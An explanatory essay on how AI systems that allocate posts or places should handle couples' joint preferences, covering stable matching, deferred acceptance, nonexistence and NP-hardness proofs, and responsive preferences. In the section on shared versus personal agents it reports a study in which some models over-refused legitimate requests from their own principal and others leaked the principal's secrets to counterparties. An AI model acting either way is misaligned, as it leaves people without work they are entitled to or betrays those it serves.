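# Joint preferences of couples and teams in AI systems that allocate or schedule for many people

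## Joint preferences, stable matching and the agent that serves many people

Some people care about an outcome only in combination with someone else's. A couple may want two jobs in the same city, and parents may want both children at the same daycare centre. A joint preference is a ranking that two or more people hold over combinations of their outcomes. The central office that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals was trying to accommodate couples in the 1960s, and AI systems that schedule or allocate for several people now face the same task. They may represent joint preferences and act on them, or they may treat each person separately.

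Suppose Dana and Eli, a couple who have just finished medical school, ask an AI assistant to find them hospital posts. The assistant is also placing several hundred other graduates, many of whom want the same posts. Dana wants a job in Boston only if Eli has one there too. The people an agent acts for are its principals, so this assistant has several hundred principals, two of whom are applying as a couple. It can't simply give Dana and Eli what they want, because it must also consider what the other graduates want and whom the hospitals prefer to hire. It therefore needs a standard for judging the assignment as a whole. For markets like this, economists most often use stability.

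### Stable matching

A matching is an assignment of people to places that respects the number of places. Leave the couple aside for a moment and take three single doctors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are applying to three hospitals with one post each. The doctors rank the hospitals and the hospitals rank the doctors:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
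| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
| Chloe | Lake | City | Hill |
| City | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Lake | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

One possible matching sends Ben to City, Chloe to Lake and Ana to Hill, which gives Ben and Chloe their first choices. But Ana prefers Lake to Hill, and Lake prefers Ana to Chloe, so both would gain if Lake hired Ana and let Chloe go. Ana and Lake form a blocking group, which is a set of people and institutions who would all rather have each other than keep what the matching gave them. A matching is stable if everyone in it finds their own assignment acceptable and it has no blocking group.

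Couples make larger blocking groups possible. If the assistant sends Dana to Boston and Eli to New York, there may be two New York hospitals that would each prefer one of them to the doctor it got. Dana, Eli and both hospitals would then gain by abandoning the assignment. *Matching with Couples*, a survey by Biró and Klijn, therefore counts a couple and two hospitals as a group that can block, in addition to the usual single applicant and hospital.

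A clearinghouse is a central body that collects rankings and computes the matching. Stability matters to it because participants can often make their own arrangements instead. In his Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, Roth (2012) describes the aim as ensuring that people cannot do better by dealing outside the marketplace. Some evidence that stability matters comes from Britain, where regions of the National Health Service set up clearinghouses for new doctors in the 1960s and, lacking a detailed description of the American one, chose different rules. The stable procedures in Cardiff and (from 1969) Edinburgh lasted, while four of six unstable ones failed. The other two, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, each matched students from one medical school to one hospital, where graduates presumably had few rival offers.

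Eight cases are a small sample, and the regions differed in more than their matching rules. Roth and the economist John Kagel therefore compared a stable and an unstable procedure in the laboratory, with about a dozen positions in each market, and the stable one again did better. This is decent evidence that stability helps keep people in a clearinghouse. But other goals matter too, and blocking groups are a smaller risk when an assistant arranges a family's dinner than when an organization fills thousands of jobs.

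### Deferred acceptance, round by round

In markets of single applicants a stable matching always exists, and a simple procedure finds one. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, describe the procedure, deferred acceptance. Each doctor applies to the hospital at the top of their list. Each hospital provisionally holds the best applicant it has seen so far and rejects the rest, and every rejected doctor applies to the next hospital down. No acceptance is final until the rejections stop. On the rankings above, the run takes four rounds:

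| Round | New applications | What the hospitals do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to City, Chloe to Lake | City holds Ben and rejects Ana; Lake holds Chloe |
| 2 | Ana to Lake | Lake holds Ana and rejects Chloe |
| 3 | Chloe to City | City holds Chloe and rejects Ben |
| 4 | Ben to Hill | Hill holds Ben; nobody has a rejection, so all three matches become final |

The procedure must end, because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice. The resulting matching is stable, because any doctor who would rather be at another hospital has already applied there and been rejected in favor of someone that hospital prefers, and a hospital only replaces the doctor it holds with one it prefers.

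All three doctors get their second choice. The tempting matching gave two doctors their first choice, but it would have left Ana and Lake with a reason to defect. Gale and Shapley also proved that when the doctors do the applying, each of them does at least as well as in any other stable matching. This small market has only one stable matching, so the procedure produces the same three matches if the hospitals make the offers instead.

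The hospitals' waiting matters because, if each accepted its best applicant on the spot, City would take Ben in the first round and Lake would take Chloe. Ana, rejected by City, would find Lake full and end up at Hill, which is the unstable matching again. She could have avoided this by pretending that Lake was her first choice. Boston's public schools once used an immediate-acceptance rule, and Roth's lecture explains why it made honest answers risky for parents. Deferred acceptance removes this risk for the side that applies, although no stable procedure can remove it for both sides in every market. An assistant that collects preferences also benefits from a rule that doesn't leave people worse off for telling it the truth.

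### Complements and substitutes

All of this assumes that each doctor can rank the hospitals without asking where anyone else is going. Dana and Eli can't. Here is how much they value each pair of cities, on a scale of their own:

| | Eli in Boston | Eli in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Dana in Boston | 10 | 2 |
| Dana in New York | 2 | 8 |

A complementarity exists when one outcome is worth more if another comes with it, or is worth having only then. With Dana in Boston, a Boston job for Eli is worth 8 points more to the couple than a New York job. With Dana in New York, it is worth 6 points less. Eli therefore has no score for Boston that is independent of where Dana works, and no individual scores for the two of them can be added to reproduce the table. If they could, the table's two diagonals would have the same total, since each would use both of Dana's scores and both of Eli's once, but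 the same-city diagonal adds up to 18 and the other to 4.

Adding individual scores also fails to reproduce the couple's ranking. For the sum to rank living together in Boston first, Dana and Eli must each score Boston above New York. Living together in New York then gets the lowest total, below living apart, but the couple rank it second, far above living apart. If Boston had one post to offer them and New York had two, an assistant that worked from individual scores would split them up. Dropping a link means treating a joint preference as if it were separate individual preferences, as this assistant does.

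A rule that kept couples in the same city would fix this case but miss others. In an example from Roth's lecture, a couple can have one good job and one bad job in Boston, or two pretty good jobs in New York. They would be happier in New York because, as he puts it, you cannot be happier than your spouse. Both options satisfy the same-city rule, so the rule can't capture this preference, which depends on the quality of both jobs together.

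With substitutes, by contrast, having one makes the other less necessary. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, describes a hospital that wants ten residents in one programme and five in another, but cares most about having fifteen in total. If the smaller programme fills only four of its posts, the hospital would like an eleventh resident in the larger one to make up for the missing one. Roth also describes a test, from work by the economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, that separates the two kinds of preference. If workers are substitutes and some turn down a firm's offers, the firm will not want to withdraw its offers to the others.

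Couples fail the equivalent test. When a Boston hospital rejects Dana, Eli wants to withdraw from Boston too, even though the hospital holding him wants to keep him. If that hospital rejected Ben to hold Eli, it now has an empty post and Ben has moved on to somewhere he likes less, so Ben and the hospital form a blocking group. The argument for deferred acceptance relied on hospitals only ever replacing an applicant with one they prefer, and Eli's withdrawal violates that assumption. Other procedures can fail too, since Roth showed in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching.

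Stability also has more than one reasonable definition when couples are involved. Suppose a hospital has two posts and ranks Dana first, Ben second and Eli third, and Dana and Eli are a couple who will only come together. The hospital can have the couple, or it can have Ben and an empty post. Biró and Klijn report that the Scottish scheme for allocating new doctors would assign Ben, because it ranks a couple who want the same hospital by the lower-ranked partner. Other researchers assume that the hospital would take the couple, because it prefers Dana to Ben and Eli to an empty post. The same matching can be stable under one definition and unstable under the other, so an instruction to an AI system to find a stable matching for couples is incomplete until somebody chooses a definition.

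### One shared agent or many personal ones

The discussion so far has assumed a single assistant that serves everyone, and such products now exist for households. Google Labs is extending its agent CC to groups, starting with families and households (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*). The agent has its own Google account within the group and sends every member a daily briefing (Washenko, 2026, *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*).

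Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give the shared design a mathematical form. The agent chooses the action a that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities,

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

subject to rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. It may look as if a sum over individuals must drop every link, given what happened with the table of cities. It need not. Each utility in the formula depends on the whole action, and for our assistant the action is the entire matching, so Dana's utility can depend on where Eli goes. The link disappears if whoever builds the system defines Dana's utility over Dana's post alone. That is an easy shortcut to take, because it replaces a table of pairs with two short lists.

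Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect language models to be weak here. Developers train them on conversations with one user. When several people write to the same model, the usual interfaces combine their messages into a single user turn, with a name before each message, and training from human feedback typically reduces preferences to one reward score. They argue that this leaves a model without an explicit representation of who wants what, or of trade-offs between users. Because this argument is about how developers build the models, only tests can show whether a given model overcomes the handicap.

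In the alternative design, each person has their own agent, and the agents negotiate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that already deal with outsiders on one person's behalf, such as Pine AI, which disputes bills by telephone. The AI company Anthropic covers this case in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The document defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including Anthropic, its business customers and users. Another person's agent in a negotiation is not a principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent their interests.

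This arrangement is awkward for a couple because, if Dana and Eli have separate agents, neither agent has both of them as principals, and their joint preference exists only in what the two agents tell each other. Dana's agent would have to tell Eli's that she will turn down Boston unless he can go too, and perhaps hide this from a hospital that is about to make her an offer. Li and Shi tested 13 models on loyalty to a principal under pressure from a counterparty. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases, while three failed in more than half because they refused so much, including legitimate requests from their own principal. The remedies that Li and Shi tried reduced leaks but increased refusals, or the reverse. Their counterparties are people such as used-car buyers, whose interests oppose the principal's, so we can't tell from the results how agents for two partners would work together. The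 results do suggest that an agent that guards secrets well may be slow to share the fact that a couple needs it to share.

A system can also combine these designs. One agent might act for Dana and Eli together and send their ranking of pairs to a clearinghouse that serves everybody. Both the couple's instructions to the agent and the agent's report to the clearinghouse then have to preserve the link between Dana's and Eli's preferences.

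### Where a link can be lost

A system can lose the link between partners' preferences when they report them. Eli writes that he wants Boston only if Dana gets a job there too, but the assistant stores two separate entries, each with Boston at the top. Later steps can't recover Eli's condition because it was never stored. Other systems lose only part of the link. The Scottish scheme asks each partner for an individual list and builds the joint list automatically, keeping only pairs of posts that are close together. This preserves the wish to live in one place, but gives a couple no direct way to say that they prefer two decent jobs to one excellent job and one poor one.

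The computation can drop the link between two people's preferences even when their report includes it. Suppose Dana and Eli submit a complete ranking of pairs of posts, but the program runs deferred acceptance on each of them separately and assigns Dana a post in Boston and Eli one in New York. The couple reported their preferences fully, so better questions would not have prevented this.

The remaining danger arises when the assistant finds that no stable matching exists and falls back on a default that places Dana and Eli as two single applicants. It needs some fallback because the graduates need an answer by a certain date, and Biró and Klijn point out that a mechanism has to specify a matching for cases where its algorithm fails. The choice of fallback affects who ends up worse off. The default might leave a couple apart, keep them together and leave a hospital with a grievance, or hand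 the decision back to the people concerned.

These failures can look the same from the outside, with Dana in Boston and Eli in New York, but they need different repairs. A system that asks excellent questions may still compute a bad matching. A couple may also be separated when nothing went wrong. Dana and Eli may have listed living apart as their last acceptable option, and every pair of posts they liked better may have gone to doctors whom the hospitals preferred. Distinguishing these cases requires the couple's own ranking of pairs, the matching, and the rule that produced it.

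## Proofs that a stable matching may not exist or be too hard to find

When some applicants are couples, a market may have no stable matching, so even a system with a sound program may have none to return. Roth (1984) proved this in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, while asking why couples were leaving the American clearinghouse for new doctors. Until 1983 the clearinghouse took a separate list from each spouse, and couples often found that they and the hospitals could do better by private arrangement. The clearinghouse had just adopted the natural remedy of letting couples rank pairs of posts, but Roth showed that a stable matching may still not exist, however accurately couples rank them.

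### A market with no stable matching

Roth's proof uses two couples and four hospitals. A smaller example by the economists Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn, which Roth presents in his 2007 paper on deferred acceptance, needs only three doctors: a couple, c1 and c2, and a single doctor, s. Hospitals h1 and h2 have one post each. The couple accepts only the outcome in which c1 works at h1 and c2 works at h2. Roth suggests this might be because both hospitals are in another city and the couple will move only for two good jobs.

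| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Couple (c1, c2) | c1 at h1 and c2 at h2 | Neither takes a post |
| s | h1 | h2 |
| h1 | c1 | s |
| h2 | s | c2 |

There are thirteen ways to assign three doctors to two posts, counting those that leave posts empty. The couple would refuse nine of them because they include something it has ruled out, such as a job for c1 alone or both jobs the wrong way round, so four matchings are left to check. *Some Things Couples always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings* (Klaus, Klijn and Massó, 2005) includes this right of refusal in its definition of stability, which requires a couple to prefer its assignment to having either partner, or both, turn the job down.

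| Matching | Who blocks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| c1 at h1, c2 at h2, s without a job | s and h2 | s wants a job, and h2 prefers s to c2 |
| s at h2, couple without jobs | s and h1 | s prefers h1, and h1 has an empty post |
| s at h1, couple without jobs | c1, c2, h1 and h2 | h1 prefers c1 to s, and h2 prefers c2 to an empty post |
| Nobody has a job | s and h1 | Both would rather have each other than nothing |

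Every matching fails, so this market has no stable matching. The first three matchings form a cycle. If the single doctor, s, takes c2's post at h2, then c1 leaves h1 as well. Then s moves up to the vacant post at h1, which leaves h2 empty, and the couple comes back. As with Dana and Eli in Boston, h1 loses its favourite doctor because of a decision at h2.

Roth's 1984 example shows that a stable matching can fail to exist even without a couple like this one, which would rather have no job than only one. Each of his two couples ranks all twelve ways of placing its members at the four hospitals, and each hospital ranks all four doctors. There are 24 ways to fill the posts, and Roth lists a blocking group for every one. One of the hospitals could reorder everyone below its first choice, and there would still be no stable matching. The main exception, where a stable matching always exists, is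 a market in which every couple has responsive preferences, meaning that a couple gains whenever either partner gets a post that partner prefers and the other's post stays the same.

### The same market with the link dropped

Suppose an assistant replaces the couple's single entry with two individual lists, where c1 ranks only h1 and c2 ranks only h2, and runs deferred acceptance. In the first round, c1 and s apply to h1, and c2 applies to h2. Hospital h1 holds c1 and rejects s, who applies to h2 in the second round. Hospital h2 prefers s and rejects c2, who has nowhere else to apply. The procedure ends with c1 at h1, s at h2 and c2 without a job.

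Under the stored lists, this result is excellent because both hospitals get their first choice and there is no blocking group. It is also the only stable matching for those lists, because c1 and h1 are each other's first choice, which leaves s and h2 as each other's best remaining option. But the couple has one job in a city where it wanted two or none. If c1 turns the job down, as the couple's real preferences imply, s will want to move to h1 and the cycle starts again.

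A system judged only by individual preferences can therefore look better if it drops the link between partners' preferences. The assistant that kept the link would have to report that no stable matching exists, which looks like failure, while the one that dropped it returns a matching that passes every check against its own records. A benchmark that counted stable matchings this way would rank the two assistants in the wrong order. To catch the error, an evaluator has to get the couple's ranking of pairs from a source other than the assistant's stored lists.

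Choosing the individual lists more carefully wouldn't help, just as it didn't with Dana and Eli's scores. A list for c1 alone must either include h1 or omit it, and omitting it would rule out the one outcome the couple wants.

### Why deciding is hard

With three doctors, it is easy to check every matching by hand, but the number of matchings grows quickly. Four doctors can fill four posts in 24 ways, ten can fill ten posts in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty can fill twenty posts in about 2.4 quintillion ways. A clearinghouse therefore needs a method that avoids checking most of them.

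Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Deferred acceptance is much faster than this standard requires, because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of applications. Biró and Klijn report that Hungary's university admissions scheme computes a stable matching for about 150,000 applicants in ten seconds.

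P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is in NP, because one can check a proposed matching by going through the alternatives each applicant prefers and seeing whether the hospitals would agree. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has an efficient method that always works.

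Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a stable matching exists when couples apply jointly is NP-complete, even if there are no single doctors and each hospital has one post. Ng and Hirschberg gave another proof in *Three-dimensional Stable Matching Problems*. According to Csáji, Manlove and colleagues in *Couples can be tractable* (2023), Ng and Hirschberg also showed that the problem stays hard if every couple is willing to accept any two different hospitals, and that it stays hard if the two partners apply to entirely separate groups of employers, such as universities for one and companies for the other.

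Proofs of this kind usually turn a logic puzzle into a job market. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy all of them. Two doctors and two hospitals can represent a variable such as A if each doctor's favourite hospital prefers the other doctor. These four have exactly two stable matchings, which can stand for true and false.

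It also needs alarms, which are parts that have no stable matching when they go off. The market with c1, c2 and s can serve as one if we add a hospital h3 that s likes best. If h3 hires s, the couple can take h1 and h2, and nobody has a reason to move. If h3 instead hires a doctor it prefers to s, then s competes with the couple again and there is no stable matching. The market's designer can connect alarms to switches so that an alarm goes off whenever the switches violate a condition. The whole market then has a stable matching exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding stable matchings with couples would also solve the puzzles fast. Hu and Plaxton (2026) build their proof this way in *Hospitals/Residents with Inseparable Couples*, using small markets that have exactly two stable assignments and others that have none.

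### How simple a hard market can be

*Keeping partners together* (McDermid and Manlove, 2010) proved that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete even if no hospital has more than two posts and no applicant or couple lists more than three options. An erratum later revised the proof. The couples in this result also have unusually compatible preferences. Each partner has an individual list, and the couple ranks one pair of posts above another only if neither partner does worse in it. Short lists are realistic, since the Scottish scheme for new doctors asked applicants to rank up to six hospitals.

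Biró, Manlove and McBride (2013) found hard cases among still simpler markets. In the version that Csáji and colleagues describe, there are no single doctors, every hospital has one post and ranks at most two doctors, and no couple lists more than two pairs of posts. But if every couple lists just one pair, Csáji and colleagues show that an efficient method can find a stable matching or report that none exists. Their result corrects an earlier claim that this case was hard too.

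The market with c1, c2 and s belongs to this easy class, since its couple lists a single pair. So a market can lack a stable matching even when that is easy to determine. When there is none, a natural alternative is for an assistant to choose the matching with the fewest blocking groups. Csáji and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a result close to that minimum, even when each couple lists only one pair. The guaranteed error factor can't be much smaller than the total length of the hospitals' lists.

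Another hope is that a few couples among many single applicants would make a stable matching only a little harder to find. Suppose there are k couples in a market of size n. If a method's running time were some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n, the number of couples would affect only the first factor. With ten couples and a market of size 1,000, a method that took 2^k × n² steps would need about a billion, which a modern computer can handle easily. One that took n^k steps would need 10^30.

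Marx and Schlotter proved in *Stable Assignment with Couples* that, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no method of the better kind exists for this problem. They translated a known hard problem, finding k people in a network who all know each other, into a market with couples. Biró and Klijn take this kind of hardness to mean that the problem is practically intractable even with few couples. That seems too strong, since the proof rules out only a guarantee that covers every market, and their survey reports that programs usually succeed when couples are about 5% of applicants.

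Marx and Schlotter also studied a version without rankings, in which applicants only say which posts or pairs of posts they would accept and the aim is to place as many people as possible. This is still NP-complete in general, but they found a randomized method of the better kind, so the problem is manageable when there are few couples. The Scottish scheme builds couples' joint lists automatically, and all its hospitals rank applicants by a common score. The problem remains NP-hard under these rules, but Biró and two colleagues found a method of the better kind for it too. Limiting what couples can say therefore at least makes the computation easier when there are few of them.

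### Partners who must be placed together

Some pairs only want to be in the same place. *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes* (Balasundaram, Krishnashree and colleagues, 2025) mentions siblings at daycare and refugee families who need several units of a service in one locality. A system can treat such a group as one applicant who takes up several places. The group can then report its joint preference, but a stable matching may still not exist.

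An example from McDermid and Manlove, adapted here to daycare, shows why a stable matching may not exist. Maple has two places and Oak has one. Two siblings will attend only Maple, and only together. Two other children, Finn and Gita, need one place each.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Siblings | Maple |
| Finn | Oak, then Maple |
| Gita | Maple, then Oak |
| Maple | Finn, then the siblings, then Gita |
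| Oak | Gita, then Finn |

Suppose the siblings get Maple. If Finn has the place at Oak, Gita has none, and Gita and Oak form a blocking group. If Finn doesn't have it, he has no place, and Maple would turn out both siblings to admit him. Now suppose the siblings don't get Maple. Finn and Gita can then each have their first choice, so any stable matching would have to put Finn at Oak and Gita at Maple. But Maple still has an empty place and prefers the siblings to Gita, so it would admit them and turn Gita out.

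In one of these steps, Maple gives up two children to gain one and ends up with an empty place. A daycare centre that wants to fill its places might refuse. Hu and Plaxton study a definition of stability, called coalition stability, that excludes such moves. A group of applicants and an institution can block an assignment only if all the applicants would rather be at that institution, the institution prefers each of them to everyone it turns away, and the number of occupied places doesn't fall. Under this definition the example has a stable assignment, in which the siblings go to Maple, Gita goes to Oak and Finn gets nothing. Finn can no longer displace both siblings by himself, and he can't join with Gita because Maple ranks her below them.

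Some markets have no coalition-stable assignment even under the changed definition. In July 2026 Hu and Plaxton presented an example with three hospitals and four applicants (counting a couple as one). They also proved that finding a coalition-stable assignment, or reporting that none exists, is NP-hard. This holds even if every applicant is a single person or an inseparable couple and no hospital has more than two posts, so letting couples ask only to be together does not avoid the difficulty. Rodríguez and Manlove had left the question open in their work on assigning students to courses.

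### What this means for a capable AI system

An AI system is a computer program, so these theorems apply to it, whether it works out the matching itself or writes code to do so. If P and NP are different, no AI system can be both correct and efficient on every market with couples, and more training won't change that. A promise to find a stable matching every time would also be false, because some markets have none.

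The theorems imply much less about any particular market, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as markets grow, and the proofs use elaborate constructions that nobody expects to see in a hospital's hiring round. An assistant that places three children in five daycare centres can try every combination. For larger markets, it can use a constraint solver, a general program that finds a solution meeting stated conditions or, if it runs to completion, proves that none exists. *Playing With Matches* (2010), a Simons Foundation article on matching markets, describes the problem as in some cases impossible for all practical purposes. But it also reports that over a decade in several dozen annual markets with couples, only a handful had failed to find a stable matching. Roth told the magazine that, given the theorems, designers had been "more successful than we had a right to be."

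The difficulty of finding a stable matching also doesn't justify ignoring the link between partners' preferences. A couple choosing among ten hospitals has at most a hundred pairs of posts to rank, which takes almost no space to store. The hard part is computing the matching, and an assistant that runs deferred acceptance on individual lists avoids it by solving a different problem, in which each partner's preferences are independent of the other's placement. It would be better for the assistant to search for a limited time using the couple's real preferences and report if it finds no stable matching.

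Checking a matching is usually easier than finding one, which helps people who use such a system. If an assistant proposes a matching and calls it stable, a short program can test the claim against everyone's rankings, including the rankings of pairs. A claim that no stable matching exists is harder to audit, because no known kind of short proof works for every market. Checking stability can also be hard, depending on the definition. Hu and Plaxton note that when applicants can take up any number of places, testing whether an assignment is coalition-stable is itself a hard problem.

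An assistant could also look for a stable matching by settling complaints one at a time, which is roughly how people improve a timetable by hand. Biró and Klijn give an example where this process can go on forever even though a stable matching exists. The example keeps c1, c2, s, h1 and h2 as before and adds two hospitals, g1 and g2, with one post each. The couple's first choice is now g1 for c1 and g2 for c2, and their second choice is h1 and h2. Another couple, d1 and d2, accepts only g1 for d1 and g2 for d2. Hospital g1 prefers d1 to c1, while g2 prefers c2 to d2.

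This market has a stable matching, with c1 at g1, c2 at g2, s at h1 and the other couple without jobs. But if the assistant begins by placing d1 and d2 at g1 and g2, they stay there because g1 prefers d1 to c1, while c1, c2 and s keep moving in and out of h1 and h2. No sequence of repairs leads to a stable matching, because the assistant would have to remove d1 and d2, who have no complaint and whom no blocking group can displace. So an assistant's repeated failure to satisfy everyone doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

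### Stable matchings that place different numbers of people

When a market of single applicants has several stable matchings, choosing among them affects only who goes where. Roth proved in 1984 that, if nobody is indifferent between two options, every stable matching fills the same posts and places the same doctors. Economists call this the rural hospitals theorem because it shows that a different stable procedure can't send more doctors to rural hospitals with unfilled posts. Roth later added that a hospital with an empty post in one stable matching gets the same doctors in all of them.

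Among the stable matchings for single applicants, one is best for every hospital and worst for every doctor. It fills at least as many posts as any other stable matching because it is best for the hospitals, and it places no more doctors than any other because it is worst for them. Since each filled post holds one doctor, every stable matching must fill the same number of posts and place the same number of doctors.

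With couples there may be no matching that is best for every hospital, and then the argument can't start. Take s out of the previous market, which leaves two couples and four hospitals. Biró and Klijn show that it has two stable matchings:

| | g1 | g2 | h1 | h2 | Doctors placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger matching | d1 | d2 | c1 | c2 | 4 |
| Smaller matching | c1 | c2 | empty | empty | 2 |

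In the larger matching, c1 and c2 would rather have the posts at g1 and g2, but g1 prefers d1 to c1. In the smaller one, d1 and d2 want those posts, but g2 prefers c2 to d2. In each case, the couple at g1 and g2 keeps both posts because one of the two hospitals prefers the partner it has to the rival. The smaller matching leaves h1 and h2 empty because the d couple won't accept them. Hospital g1 prefers the larger matching, while g2 prefers the smaller.

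An instruction to find a stable matching therefore does not determine whether two people or four get jobs here. The result could depend on the order in which an assistant happens to be programmed to add the couples. If it adds d1 and d2 first, it finds the larger matching, because c1 and c2 then have to settle for h1 and h2. If it adds c1 and c2 first, they take g1 and g2, and d1 and d2 get no jobs. Both matchings are stable, even when tested against the couples' full rankings of pairs. The organization running the market might reasonably prefer the larger matching, but c1 and c2 would not, and a system that has to choose needs instructions on how much weight to give the number of people placed.

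Finding the largest stable matching is no easier than finding any stable matching. Marx and Schlotter studied a limited version of the task, in which a program starts with a stable matching and searches for a larger one by changing only a few doctors' assignments. They found a reasonably fast method for cases where both the number of couples and the number of changes are small, and showed that a small number of changes is not enough by itself. In the market above, going from the smaller matching to the larger one changes all four doctors' assignments, so a program limited to three changes could not find the larger matching.

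## Joint preferences for which a stable matching always exists

Some kinds of joint preference never prevent a stable matching, so an assistant that recognises them can promise one before searching. The best-known kind is responsive preferences, where any improvement for one partner alone is also an improvement for the couple. Klaus and Klijn (2005), in *Stable Matchings and Preferences of Couples*, proved that a stable matching exists if all couples have responsive preferences. The assistant can then find one by treating each couple as two single applicants.

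### Responsive couples

A small market from Klaus and colleagues shows how this works. Kim and Lee are one couple, and Max and Nina are another. Four hospitals have one post each, and all of them rank the doctors in the same order: Lee, Max, Kim, Nina. Suppose the hospitals are all in one city, so that the couples can live together wherever they work. Each doctor then has an ordinary individual ranking:

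| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
| Lee | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
| Max | Hospital 2 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
| Nina | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 1 |

Because the hospitals rank the doctors in the same order, deferred acceptance gives each doctor in turn the best post left. Lee gets Hospital 1, Max gets 2, Kim gets 3 and Nina gets 4, which is the only stable matching of the 24 possible. Kim and Lee would rather have Kim at Hospital 1 and Lee at 2, but Hospital 1 won't replace Lee with Kim.

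The argument works for any responsive couple. Suppose deferred acceptance has placed both partners from their individual lists, and the couple would prefer a different pair of posts. At least one partner must individually prefer their new post, because otherwise making the two moves one at a time would never leave the couple better off. But that partner has already applied to the new hospital, which rejected them for someone it prefers, so it won't agree to the move now. Neither partner will want to resign, since nobody applies for a post they like less than having none.

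An algorithm designed for couples can do worse in this market. The one that the American clearinghouse first used in 1998 adds couples one at a time and lets each apply for pairs of posts. Klaus and colleagues found that it cycles forever here. Max starts at Hospital 2 and Nina at Hospital 3. Kim then applies to Hospital 1 and Lee to Hospital 2, where Lee displaces Max, so Nina leaves too. Max and Nina next take posts at Hospitals 1 and 3, which displaces Kim, so Lee leaves. Kim then takes Hospital 2 while Lee displaces Max from Hospital 1, so Nina leaves again. Max then displaces Kim from Hospital 2 and Nina returns to Hospital 3, and the cycle repeats.

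Kim and Lee could end the loop by settling for Hospitals 3 and 1, but the algorithm always gives them their favourite available pair. Klaus and Klijn (2005), in *Paths to Stability for Matching Markets with Couples*, proved that choosing at random is enough to escape such loops. If all couples are responsive, a process that repeatedly picks a blocking group at random and gives it what it wants reaches a stable matching with probability one. They say their results also hold for triples and larger groups, such as a family or several friends.

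A responsive couple can still do worse by using separate lists. Suppose Hospital A would hire either Rosa or her partner Sam but prefers Rosa, and Hospital B would hire only Rosa. Rosa and Sam each prefer A to B and B to no job, and as a couple they prefer two jobs to one. Deferred acceptance on their individual lists gives Rosa the post at A and leaves Sam without a job. This matching is stable because Hospital A won't exchange Rosa for Sam. Placing Rosa at B and Sam at A is also stable, because Rosa doesn't want to take her partner's job. An assistant that works from separate lists will never find the second matching, because on those lists Rosa and Hospital A form a blocking group. Biró and Klijn report that even with responsive couples, stable matchings can fill different numbers of posts, and that no stable procedure makes honest reporting the best strategy for every couple.

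To check whether a couple is responsive, an assistant has to ask about pairs of posts, one for each partner. It can take any two posts that Dana might get and ask whether her preference between them depends on where Eli works. If her preference reverses even once, the couple isn't responsive. A complete ranking of pairs contains all the comparisons needed for this check, but a short list of favourite pairs may omit some. An assistant that has collected only each partner's individual list can't tell whether the couple is responsive.

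### Couples who want to live in the same city

Klaus and Klijn's theorem also covers weakly responsive preferences, which have to follow the rule only for acceptable posts. Couples may rank options that include unacceptable posts more freely. As Biró and Klijn state the result, if even one couple isn't weakly responsive, there are responsive preferences for the other couples that leave the market without a stable matching. This assumes that the couples are averse to unemployment in a sense that the theorem specifies. An assistant therefore can't promise a stable matching in advance when some couples aren't weakly responsive, though a particular market with such couples may still have one. *Corrigendum to "Stable matchings and preferences of couples"* (Klaus, Klijn and Nakamura, 2009) corrected an omission in the definition of weak responsiveness and adjusted both results.

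A couple's wish to live together is enough to violate the condition. In another example from Klaus and colleagues, Hospitals 1 and 2 are in one city and Hospitals 3 and 4 are in another, far away. All four doctors individually rank the hospitals from 1 to 4, and every hospital now ranks Kim first, then Max, Nina and Lee. Both couples most prefer Hospitals 1 and 2, in either order, then 3 and 4, and only then posts in different cities. Kim and Lee therefore prefer Hospital 1 to Hospital 3 for Kim if Lee works at Hospital 2, but Hospital 3 to Hospital 1 if Lee works at Hospital 4, so no single ranking for Kim can express both preferences.

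If an assistant used the individual rankings anyway, Kim would go to Hospital 1, Max to 2, Nina to 3 and Lee to 4, which would separate both couples. Kim and Lee could then form a blocking group with Hospital 3, which prefers Kim to Nina. Placing Kim and Lee at Hospitals 1 and 2 and Max and Nina at 3 and 4 is stable and keeps both couples together. The clearinghouse algorithm that cycled in the one-city market finds this matching. The better method depends on what the couples want, so an assistant has to learn that before choosing one.

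Most real couples seem to resemble the second market. Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013), in *Matching with Couples*, studied the lists that applicants for American psychology internships submitted from 1999 to 2007. About 19 couples applied each year, and almost all of their lists violated Klaus and Klijn's condition. On average, 73% of the pairs on a couple's list put both partners in the same region. Couples may not have reported what they really wanted, but it is hard to see why so many would invent a wish to live near each other. Klaus and Klijn call their condition "quite restrictive" and present it as a dividing line between positive and negative results.

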